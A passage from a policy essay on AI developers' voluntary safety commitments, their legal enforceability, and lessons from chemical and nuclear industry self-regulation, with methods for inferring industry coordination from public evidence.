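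But the old commitment was weaker than many people had assumed, because the clause letting Anthropic reconsider its safeguards if a rival was less careful had been in a footnote since October 2024. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred an openly weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow. They are probably right, but the critics still have a serious point, because Anthropic gave up the commitment before anyone could see whether it would honour it. The company acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, "has not yet arisen".

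The revision is also in tension with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul, where signatories undertook, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains why, as Anthropic did at length. No one is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

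The consequences for Anthropic have been mild. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but still gave its framework a B-, the highest mark among the nine companies. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own pause commitments, so Anthropic lost little by comparison with its main rivals.

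Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify its board, but it only "may" tell the public. An outside firm will check each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but will not judge whether the results were safe. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose further changes to it, which the board can approve after consulting the trust.

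### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

The commitments carry no penalties, but a company that breaks them can sometimes be liable under other laws. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 Facebook settled such a case by accepting an order not to misrepresent how it protected users' information. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

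An AI company would risk action by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deception if it advertised that independent experts test every model and then released one that nobody outside the company had tested. But a first breach usually leads to an order instead of a fine, and the FTC would have trouble enforcing many of the actual commitments. It could hardly prove that a company had failed to give "significant attention" to a risk, and a company doesn't deceive anyone merely by announcing that its policy will change. Investors can also sue over false statements, although American courts often find general statements about caring for safety too vague to mislead them.

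California's SB 53 is more direct, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company complies with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The fine is small for these companies, since the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

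The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines, as Meta did in 2025, remains subject to the Act. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

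Suppose a company's published framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company releases one without that test. California could seek a fine because the company broke its own framework. The AI Office could demand documents, and the Commission could fine the company if the omission also breached the Act. The FTC would have to show that the promise had misled customers. If the company instead deleted the promise a week before the release, California's law would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but not to restore the test. The EU could still object if the weaker framework no longer met the Act's requirements.

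This gives companies a reason to promise less in the documents that the law covers. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary scaling policy, which uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that differs from the definition in California's SB 53. A court might decide that only the compliance framework is enforceable under that law, and the company could then depart from its scaling policy without being fined for doing so.

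The 2026 accord could gain legal force in the same way. If a signatory committed in its California framework to having an independent auditor review its controls every year, the attorney general could act if it skipped a review. The accord, as reported, does not call for this, and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against it.

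## Whether joint self-regulation raises or lowers standards

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because it expected its rivals to keep developing AI if it stopped. If developers could hold one another to the same safeguards, none of them would have that reason to back out. But they could also agree on weaker safeguards. The chemical and nuclear industries have regulated themselves jointly for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results.

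### The case for acting together

A developer that spends an extra three months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If all developers spend the extra three months, none of them loses customers because of the delay.

Competitors also share a reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry suffered for it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to want its careless rivals to improve.

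Small teams can learn from large ones. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators regulate themselves, about a third of the technical staff are on loan, mostly from the operators. They stay for 18 to 24 months and return knowing how other plants work. Governments can benefit too, because they deal with one practice instead of many. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, uses operating data that INPO collects, so it doesn't have to gather the same data itself.

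### The case against

An association that depends on its members' consent will struggle to adopt a rule that one of them rejects. If five developers would accept a three-month audit and the sixth will accept only two weeks, a unanimous rule will require only two weeks. The five can still do more, but they have less reason to once two weeks officially counts as enough. The German car makers went further by telling one another that they would not exceed the legal minimum. Groups including Oxfam and Transparency International warn in *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about corporate climate standards, that pass/fail tests can entrench the status quo for a similar reason.

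Members may also write rules that suit companies like themselves. Google could easily afford a $5 million audit, but the expense could keep a start-up out of any market where customers insist on one. The people who would suffer most from an accident usually have no vote on the rules.

The third objection is that a show of action delays law. After political opposition blocked rules on the toxic ash from American coal-fired power stations, the utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. The plan did not prevent the 2008 collapse of an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee, which released more than a billion gallons of ash, though regulation might not have prevented it either.

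### A two-company example

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both promised to adopt a safety measure. Each adoption costs the adopter 3 units and gives each company a benefit worth 2, because fewer accidents protect both companies' reputations.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not comply** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

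If both companies comply, each gains 2 from its own measure and 2 from the other's and gives up 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one complies, it gains 2 and gives up 3, for a net loss of 1, while its rival gains 2 and gives up nothing.

Whatever B does, A gains an extra 2 and loses 3 by complying, so it is always better off by 1 if it doesn't comply. The same is true of B. If neither complies, both end up with 0, although both would have had 1 if they had both complied.

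A penalty above 1 reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that free-rides gets 0.5 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 it would get by complying. If its rival doesn't comply either, it gets −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from complying alone. This assumes that every breach is detected. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if nobody inspects, no penalty is large enough. Companies that intend to comply have good reason to want penalties, which protect them from ending up with −1. According to the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the chemical industry, most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on coercing the few that free-ride.

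Companies that deal with each other year after year may keep complying without a formal penalty. Suppose each complies until the other stops, and then never complies again. A company that cheats gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 every year. Cheating leaves it no better off as long as it values each year's gains at least half as much as the previous year's. But this works only if each company can see what the other does, and a developer that expects the race to end in two years may give little weight to gains after that.

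The same two companies could also agree on a worse measure. Suppose that half of each benefit of 2 comes from fewer accidents and half from the government's trust. A cheaper measure costs 0.5 and prevents no accidents, but officials can't tell it from the real one. If both companies adopt it, each gains 1 in trust from its own measure and 1 from the other's. After paying 0.5, each is left with 1.5, more than the 1 it would get if both adopted the real measure, but the public is no safer. The companies need no penalty to enforce this agreement, because each gains 0.5 from adopting the cheap measure even if the other doesn't. If officials could tell the difference, the cheap measure would earn no trust and each company would lose 0.5.

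The companies need to agree because if A adopted the real measure and B the cheap one, officials might compare the two and start asking questions. King and Lenox call a shared standard of this kind a "smoke screen". Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the poor performers. A penalty would only enforce whatever the companies agreed, so someone outside the agreement has to be able to judge the measure itself.

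### Responsible Care: a code without inspection

The main trade association of the American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Its members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify what results a company should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

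Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

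King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by following 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

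When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than comparable firms, and they then improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That second analysis could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so King and Lenox are rightly cautious about claiming that membership did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but this does not show that Responsible Care worked, because the improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members and not among members.

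Comparisons like this are weakened by the fact that firms choose whether to join. If firms that find it hard to cut pollution join for the good publicity, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana, but would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, membership is a likely cause.

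The published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase offset roughly four years of average reductions. The draft used a smaller sample, and its main estimates showed no significant effect in either direction. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution than that it increased pollution by 15.9%.

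The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

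This is probably because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its workers, whereas everyday emissions mostly harm other people. In the two-company example, a measure that cost a company 3 and brought that same company 4 would need no penalty. The company would only have to learn about it, and associations are good at teaching. Similarly, members of the Frontier Model Forum may share jailbreaks successfully without sanctions, because each wants to protect its own model. An agreement to hold back a profitable model would be much harder to sustain.

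### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association overhauled Responsible Care, and from 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise". He also argues that effective schemes rely on pressure from outside the industry and often use third parties to check compliance.

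Later studies found less evidence that outside auditors help. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared member and non-member plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

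The auditors may still have had an effect too small for either study to detect. There may also have been less left for them to improve. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had come to require more of it. This is also evidence against the idea that self-regulation always delays law, although the law might have changed sooner without it.

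The findings give reason to doubt that external auditors will make the 2026 accord work, because an auditor can confirm every year that a company follows its own procedures even if the results don't improve.

### INPO: inspection with consequences

American nuclear operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the change in the industry that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could have ruined all the operators.

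INPO describes its methods in its own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It had four things that Responsible Care at first lacked:

- **Inspection.** Plants receive an evaluation about every two years. For the largest reviews, 18 to 25 experts come to the site, including people who work at other companies' plants. They watch the staff at work and see how they handle simulated emergencies.
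- **Ranking.** The team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the result in person.
- **Penalties.** The operators' shared insurer receives the reports, and poor results can raise a company's premiums. If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO takes the matter to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.
- **A regulator behind it.** The NRC can shut a plant. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO undertakes to make sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

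James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, attributed its success partly to the numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and the insurance rates. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of around $110 million. That is about $5 million per member, roughly ten times the Forum's revenue per member.

Safety in the nuclear industry has improved a great deal. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission, found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since the accident. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO, because the NRC also strengthened its oversight after Three Mile Island and every operator belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The studies that found little benefit from Responsible Care therefore had a stronger design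 than any of the evidence in INPO's favor, even though INPO's record looks much better.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so INPO should act before a plant falls below the NRC's. He named Davis-Besse as one of several plants where INPO had failed to do so.

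An industry can also use a good record to argue for less public oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* reports that in 2017 the nuclear industry proposed replacing the NRC's engineering inspections with operators' self-assessments.

### Which of these AI companies have

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | AI developers, December 2026 |
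|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | Joint teams, about every two years | Self-assessment; some firms volunteered for peer review | Each signatory of the accord is to hire its own auditor |
| **Ranking** | Confidential score from 1 to 5 | None by outside inspectors | Public scores from researchers, mostly without inside access |
| **Penalties** | Higher premiums; pressure on the board; suspension | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | None that the Forum or the accord has made public |
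| **Regulator** | The NRC, which can shut a plant | Environmental agencies, which did not enforce the codes | California and the EU can impose fines; no US agency licenses models |

Self-regulation by AI developers currently looks more like the early chemical programme than like INPO. The accord's auditors could bring it closer to INPO, but each will work for one company and apply that company's own standard, so nobody will be able to rank the six signatories by comparing the audit reports. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might make the reports easier to compare, but without federal oversight it would lack what made the rest of INPO's design effective.

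In one respect, the AI companies start from a better position than the chemical firms did. The chemical programme attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, whereas the Forum's members had the best disclosure records in Wang and colleagues' study. They may have less need to use membership to hide poor performance. But companies with good records can still let their standards slip together, and the chemical firms' first results also looked good until someone compared them with those of firms outside the programme.

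### Where the analogy is weak

Nuclear operators had unusually good conditions for cooperation. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation limited competition between them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to the utility in the next state, but an AI developer that delays a model might lose its customers within weeks.

An accident may also divide AI companies, whereas it would unite nuclear operators. If one company's agents attack a hospital, the public may turn against AI in general, or customers may move to a rival that seems safer, in which case the rival gains from the accident. The payoff of 2 that each company gets from the other's safety measure would then shrink or even turn negative, and companies would have less reason, or none, to help a competitor improve.

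Nuclear operators can't easily leave INPO, either. They need a federal licence and insurance, and every licence holder is a member. An AI developer can stay out of the Forum and refuse to sign the accord, and a Chinese company is largely beyond the reach of both. If the members' rules became expensive to follow, some customers would move to developers that had never accepted them.

Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Inspectors can count unplanned reactor shutdowns and read staff radiation badges, and King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports from one of the most closely measured industries in the country. They doubted that anyone could repeat their study in many other industries. Nobody has a comparable figure for how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon, so an AI inspector would have to rely on tests that the companies still disagree about. The inspector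 would also have to work faster than INPO does, because a developer can release several models in the two years between plant visits.

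## How to test for coordination with public evidence

Judging whether AI developers' joint decisions help the public requires knowing which decisions are joint. Outsiders seldom see the meetings, only what companies do afterwards, and AI developers do many similar things. They publish safety frameworks in the same month, test for the same dangers, and may soon hire the same auditors. Public documents can narrow down the reasons for these similarities, but only if readers have worked out what evidence to expect for each possible reason.

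### Three explanations for similar behaviour

Suppose four developers all start spending three weeks testing each model before release. Each may have worked out alone that three weeks is enough to find most problems, which would be independent choice. A new law may require three weeks, which would be a common cause. Or the companies' safety staff may have met and settled on three weeks, which would be coordination.

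| | Independent choice | Common cause | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Dates are scattered | Dates bunch around an outside event | Dates bunch without an outside event, or all miss a deadline by the same amount |
| **Wording** | Each company uses its own terms | Companies share terms from a law or public template | Companies share terms that appear in no public source |
| **Choice of supplier** | Choices roughly follow market shares | Companies pick a firm that dominates the market or that a rule favours | Companies pick the same firm although they had good alternatives |
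| **Members and non-members** | They differ only as their size and skills would suggest | Every company exposed to the cause acts alike | Companies that met act alike, and similar companies that did not meet act differently |

More than one explanation can apply to the same case. The jointly agreed deadlines of the 2026 accord came from coordination, but they will also be a common cause of whatever the companies do to meet them. A company that copies a Forum brief after finding it online has only responded to a public document, even though the members who wrote the brief coordinated. Companies that wanted to hide an agreement could also vary their dates and wording.

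Agreement on a shared standard makes companies more alike but not necessarily better, so the last row of the table is easy to misread. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the Forum's six members averaged 24% and the other six companies averaged 14%. But the members' scores ranged from 18% to 34% and the others' from 8% to 24%. Both ranges span 16 points, so the members' scores were spread as widely as the others'.

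The scores for the 2023 White House commitments show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues gave members an average of 74.4% and non-members 40.7%. Members' scores were also closer together, but that difference disappears if Apple, a late signatory with the lowest score, is excluded. In both studies, members scored higher than non-members but did not resemble one another more closely. This is better evidence that the Forum attracts a certain kind of company than that its members follow a common standard. Comparing the documents clause by clause could still reveal agreement on a single clause that a total score hides.

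### Which evidence counts for most

The best public evidence of coordination is a statement by the companies that they have agreed on something. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* confirms the members' 2025 agreement to share information, so there is no need to infer it from their behaviour. But it does not show that members agreed on how to respond to what they learn. An industry forum may also overstate how firmly its members agree, because agreement makes the forum look more useful.

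Working group records and drafts come next, because they can show how a position developed. According to its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum held "bi-monthly" meetings on biosafety with experts from inside and outside the companies, which informed three of its briefs. Minutes might show that one member wanted a lower danger threshold and gave way, and successive drafts might show whose wording survived. The Forum has published the briefs, but its publications include no minutes or drafts.

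A citation shows that one body could have got an idea from another. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk assessments draw on feedback from "industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum" where appropriate. It lists the Forum alongside academics, independent experts, the US government and the European Commission. This is good evidence that the Forum has some influence on OpenAI's assessments, but it doesn't show which judgement changed, or whether any other member changed the same one.

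Shared wording is weaker evidence, because companies read the same public texts. OpenAI's framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California's SB 53 uses both figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, so any company that writes a framework to comply with that law is likely to repeat them, even if it never discussed them privately with OpenAI.

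The structure of a document can also have a public source. The Forum divided safety frameworks into five components in November 2024, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* had noted that September that METR outlined five main components of its own. Advisers can spread ideas too. If SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, had also advised another company, the two frameworks might have resembled each other even if the companies had never spoken.

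A reader should therefore set aside every phrase that appears in a law, a government statement or a published template, and compare the remaining text. Shared mistakes are especially useful, because two companies are less likely to make the same strange error independently than to write the same correct statement. Two audit policies that both cite a clause that doesn't exist would suggest copying, although the error could also come from a law firm that both companies use.

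Different wording doesn't rule out agreement either, since two companies can describe the same threshold in different terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to put companies' thresholds into comparable terms and applies it to three kinds of risk. For biological risk, the method identified what evidence was missing but could not produce a defensible minimum threshold. So even a careful comparison may not show whether two companies have set the same limit.

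Timing is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. A cluster of safety frameworks appeared around the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, but *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) identifies the summit as the deadline set in Seoul, which is enough to explain the cluster. Timing is more informative when nobody can find an outside event to explain it.

### Where to look

The Frontier Model Forum's publications are the easiest place to start, because the Forum dates them. In the summer of 2026 it issued three briefs, on securing AI agents, testing models in several languages, and AI agents that work with biological tools. If most members change their policies on one of these subjects in 2027, a reader can check whether the new policies use the brief's distinctive terms and whether non-members' policies do too.

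The Forum's tax returns are also public. Form 990, the return that American non-profits file, lists directors and the highest-paid outside contractors. Non-profits must also use it to report significant changes to their governing documents, so if the Forum adopted a rule for expelling members, the return might be the first public evidence of it. The return can appear more than ten months after the end of the year it covers, so it is mainly useful for confirming existing suspicions.

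US agencies usually publish the letters they receive when they consult the public. The Forum wrote to NIST in September 2025 about a planned standard for testing AI. In March 2026 it answered questions from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of AI agents. A reader can compare the Forum's letters with those its members sent separately. If two members make the same unusual argument, with its points in the same order, they may have worked from a shared draft. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together, so a shared draft would be evidence of contact but not of wrongdoing.

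Freedom of information requests could reveal more about the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman head the task force. The Freedom of Information Act covers both their agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director attended the December meeting with the companies. It does not cover the president's closest personal advisers. Researchers could request the agenda, the attendance list and any definitions that companies submitted. Agencies can withhold classified material, internal advice and confidential business information, so the most interesting pages may be heavily redacted. Even the attendance list alone would help, because it would show which companies had the chance to reach an agreement.

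Listed companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also file the proxy statement they send shareholders before each annual meeting, which usually describes the board's committees. The proxy statement may show whether a signatory set up a new committee for the accord or gave the work to an existing one. These filings are often vague about safety, but companies have reason to check them because a false statement can lead to a lawsuit.

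Internal messages usually become public only through a court case or an official investigation. If the subscribers' lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google survives its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand emails and minutes. The judge may let the companies keep much of that material confidential, in which case the public would see mainly what the lawyers quoted in filings or showed at trial.

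### A real example: who published a safety framework

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all six members of the Forum, had published a safety framework. METR lists the same 12 as Stelling and colleagues, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not published one.

If 12 of the 20 names were drawn at random, the probability of drawing all six members would be 0.024, or about one in 42. There are C(20,12) = 125,970 possible draws. In a draw that includes all six members, the other six names must come from the 14 non-members, which can happen in C(14,6) = 3,003 ways. Dividing 3,003 by 125,970 gives the probability.

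Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the calculation tests only whether membership and publication are unrelated, and companies can have ordinary reasons to join and to publish, so it doesn't show that the probability of coordination is 97.6%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released frameworks before the Seoul summit, as METR noted in 2024, so discussions of how to keep the Seoul promise cannot have led to them. Of the remaining 17 signatories, nine published frameworks, including the other three forum members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If those nine were chosen at random, the probability that all three members would be among them is C(14,6)/C(17,9), or 3,003 divided by 24,310. This is 0.12, or about one in eight, so the result is not very surprising.

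The result also depends on what counts as a framework. METR does not count IBM's summary of its AI governance or Samsung's framework for AI on devices. Counting both would bring the total to 14.

| Companies in the comparison | Probability if 12 published | Probability if 14 published |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 signatories | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| The 17 without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.12 | 0.24 |

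An analyst could argue for coordination by reporting only the 0.024, or against it by reporting only the 0.24. It is more honest to report all four figures, or to choose one definition before doing the calculation.

Selection bias is a more serious problem than the choice of definition. A company that meets the Frontier Model Forum's safety criteria for admission would be more likely than most to publish a safety framework even if it never joined.

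Members are also large, and large companies can more easily spare the staff to write one. A fairer comparison might match Amazon, Meta and Microsoft with IBM, Nvidia and Samsung, three other very large signatories. By METR's count, all three members and Nvidia published one. Four companies picked at random from these six would include all three members one time in five.

Ideally, a researcher would follow the same companies before and after they joined the Forum, which would remove the effect of lasting differences such as size. But Amazon and Meta joined only a day before the Seoul commitments, so any effect of joining is almost impossible to separate from the effect of making the commitments.

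A much smaller probability would not solve the selection problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six Forum members took the top six places among 16 companies, which would happen by chance only once in 8,008 times. All six had also signed in July 2023, in the earliest round. The only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 36.7%, so early signing alone does not explain the members' high scores. But Inflection was far smaller than the tech giants among the members and lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how Google or Amazon would have scored outside the Forum.

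### An invented example: four companies hire the same auditor

Suppose four developers announce that they have hired the same auditor. The companies, the auditor and all the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose five audit firms can do the work, and four companies choose independently, each equally likely to choose any of the five. Whichever firm one company chooses, each of the other three has a one in five chance of choosing it too, so the probability that all four choose the same firm is (1/5)³, or 0.008.

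Now suppose that one well-known audit firm has 70% of the market and the other four have 7.5% each. If four companies each choose a firm without speaking to each other, the probability that they all choose the same one is 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.075⁴, or about 0.24.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how often coordinating companies would produce a match. They might agree on what an audit covers but let each company choose its own auditor, so suppose they would hire the same firm half the time. A match is then about 62 times as probable under coordination as under independent choice if five firms are equally likely to be chosen (0.5 divided by 0.008), but only about twice as probable if one firm is dominant (0.5 divided by 0.24).

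The result also depends on how likely the reader thought coordination was before the announcement. An estimate of 20% is odds of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 62 raises the probability to about 94%, but multiplying them by two raises it to only about 34%. The table shows the results for other starting estimates.

| Estimate before the announcement | After it, with five equally likely firms | After it, with one dominant firm |
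|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 10% |
| 20% | 94% | 34% |
| 50% | 98% | 68% |

A journalist who discovers that companies share an auditor should first ask how many firms could have done the job. There may be very few, because auditors of frontier models need unusual technical skills and strict security. A government list of approved auditors, or an insurer that preferred one firm, would also make it more likely that companies chose the same auditor without coordinating.

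The calculation assumes that the reader planned in advance to look at auditors. If the four companies had hired different firms but paid the same fee, or started on the same day, someone could have treated that as suspicious instead. With enough features to compare, some will match by chance. Readers can guard against this by writing down beforehand which similarities would count as evidence.

### How to read the companies' next steps

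The accord's earliest deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, so there is still time to make such a list. The dates themselves should not be on it, because the government set them with the companies.

A shared departure from the dates would be stronger evidence of coordination. If all six board committees missed their January target and first met in the same week of March, the deadline could not explain the shared timing, and readers would need to look for another event that did.

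The best test compares definitions and audit terms across three groups of companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord and belong to the Forum. Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but don't belong to the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but didn't sign.

| Companies that use the same definition or term | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| All six signatories, but not Amazon or Microsoft | The accord's meetings or the task force |
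| All six Forum members, but not Nvidia or SpaceX | The Forum |
| Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Discussion among the four, at the Forum or elsewhere, or needs that the four share |
| All eight companies | A law, a public template or an audit firm's standard contract |
| A mixture from all three groups | Independent choice, or copying between individual companies |

Amazon and Microsoft have not promised to hire auditors under the accord, so they may have no audit terms to compare. The test will work better on questions that both companies' safety frameworks also address, such as who counts as an independent assessor.

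The groups are also very small. If six of the eight companies share a term purely by chance, there is a one in 28 chance that they are exactly the Forum's members, and the same chance that they are exactly the accord's signatories. A reader who would treat either match as meaningful therefore has a one in 14 chance of a false alarm. Across 14 such terms, the reader should expect about one false alarm, so a single match would mean little, but several would be hard to dismiss as chance.

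Shared wording is weaker evidence of coordination when it also appears in a public source. The White House statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, refers to "critical areas" and to models that might access systems "in unexpected ways". If all six companies repeat these phrases in their roadmaps, they may have copied them from the statement. It would be stronger evidence if they all defined critical areas as the same three risks and omitted the same fourth.

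Public guidance could also make the audits alike. OpenAI released *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test set-up, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A rival could copy the whole list without contacting OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is also public, so the terms it uses for its members' practices could spread the same way.

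Restrictions that no public document recommends, such as a ban on interviewing engineers or a company veto over what the auditor publishes, would be much stronger evidence of coordination. A company might well want either restriction for itself, but it might not have risked looking evasive by adopting it alone.

Readers also need to know what each company did before the accord. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). If Anthropic hires an auditor to do similar work, it will be continuing an existing policy. If it instead narrows the work to match the audit its rivals have chosen, possible explanations include coordination and a wish to save money.

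### What public evidence cannot show

Public evidence cannot prove that no private conversation took place, because executives can reach an understanding over dinner without writing anything down. In the German diesel case, any owner could look up the size of a car's AdBlue tank, but not why the company had chosen that size. The cartel was exposed only because Daimler reported it.

Public evidence also can't show what a company would have done alone. If a developer commissions a three-week audit, outsiders can't tell whether, before talking to its rivals, it had planned a six-week audit or no audit at all. Internal drafts might show the original plan, but they would record only what people chose to write.

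For the same reasons, a search of public sources that finds no evidence of coordination is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose again that a reader puts the probability of coordination at 20%, and that coordination would leave a public trace only one time in ten. Finding nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 18%. If a court had instead forced the companies to hand over their messages, and searching those messages would reveal any coordination nine times in ten, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 2%.

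Even behaviour that seems to contradict coordination may be only weak evidence against it. If the four invented companies had not all hired the same auditor in the market with five equally likely firms, a reader who started at 20% should still put the probability of coordination at about 11%, because companies that had agreed on the content of the audits would fail to choose the same auditor half the time.

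A company that refuses to release the minutes of a safety meeting may be hiding an agreement to test less, or it may be protecting the details of an unfixed jailbreak. Companies with no such agreement also rarely publish their minutes, so a refusal is very weak evidence of coordination.
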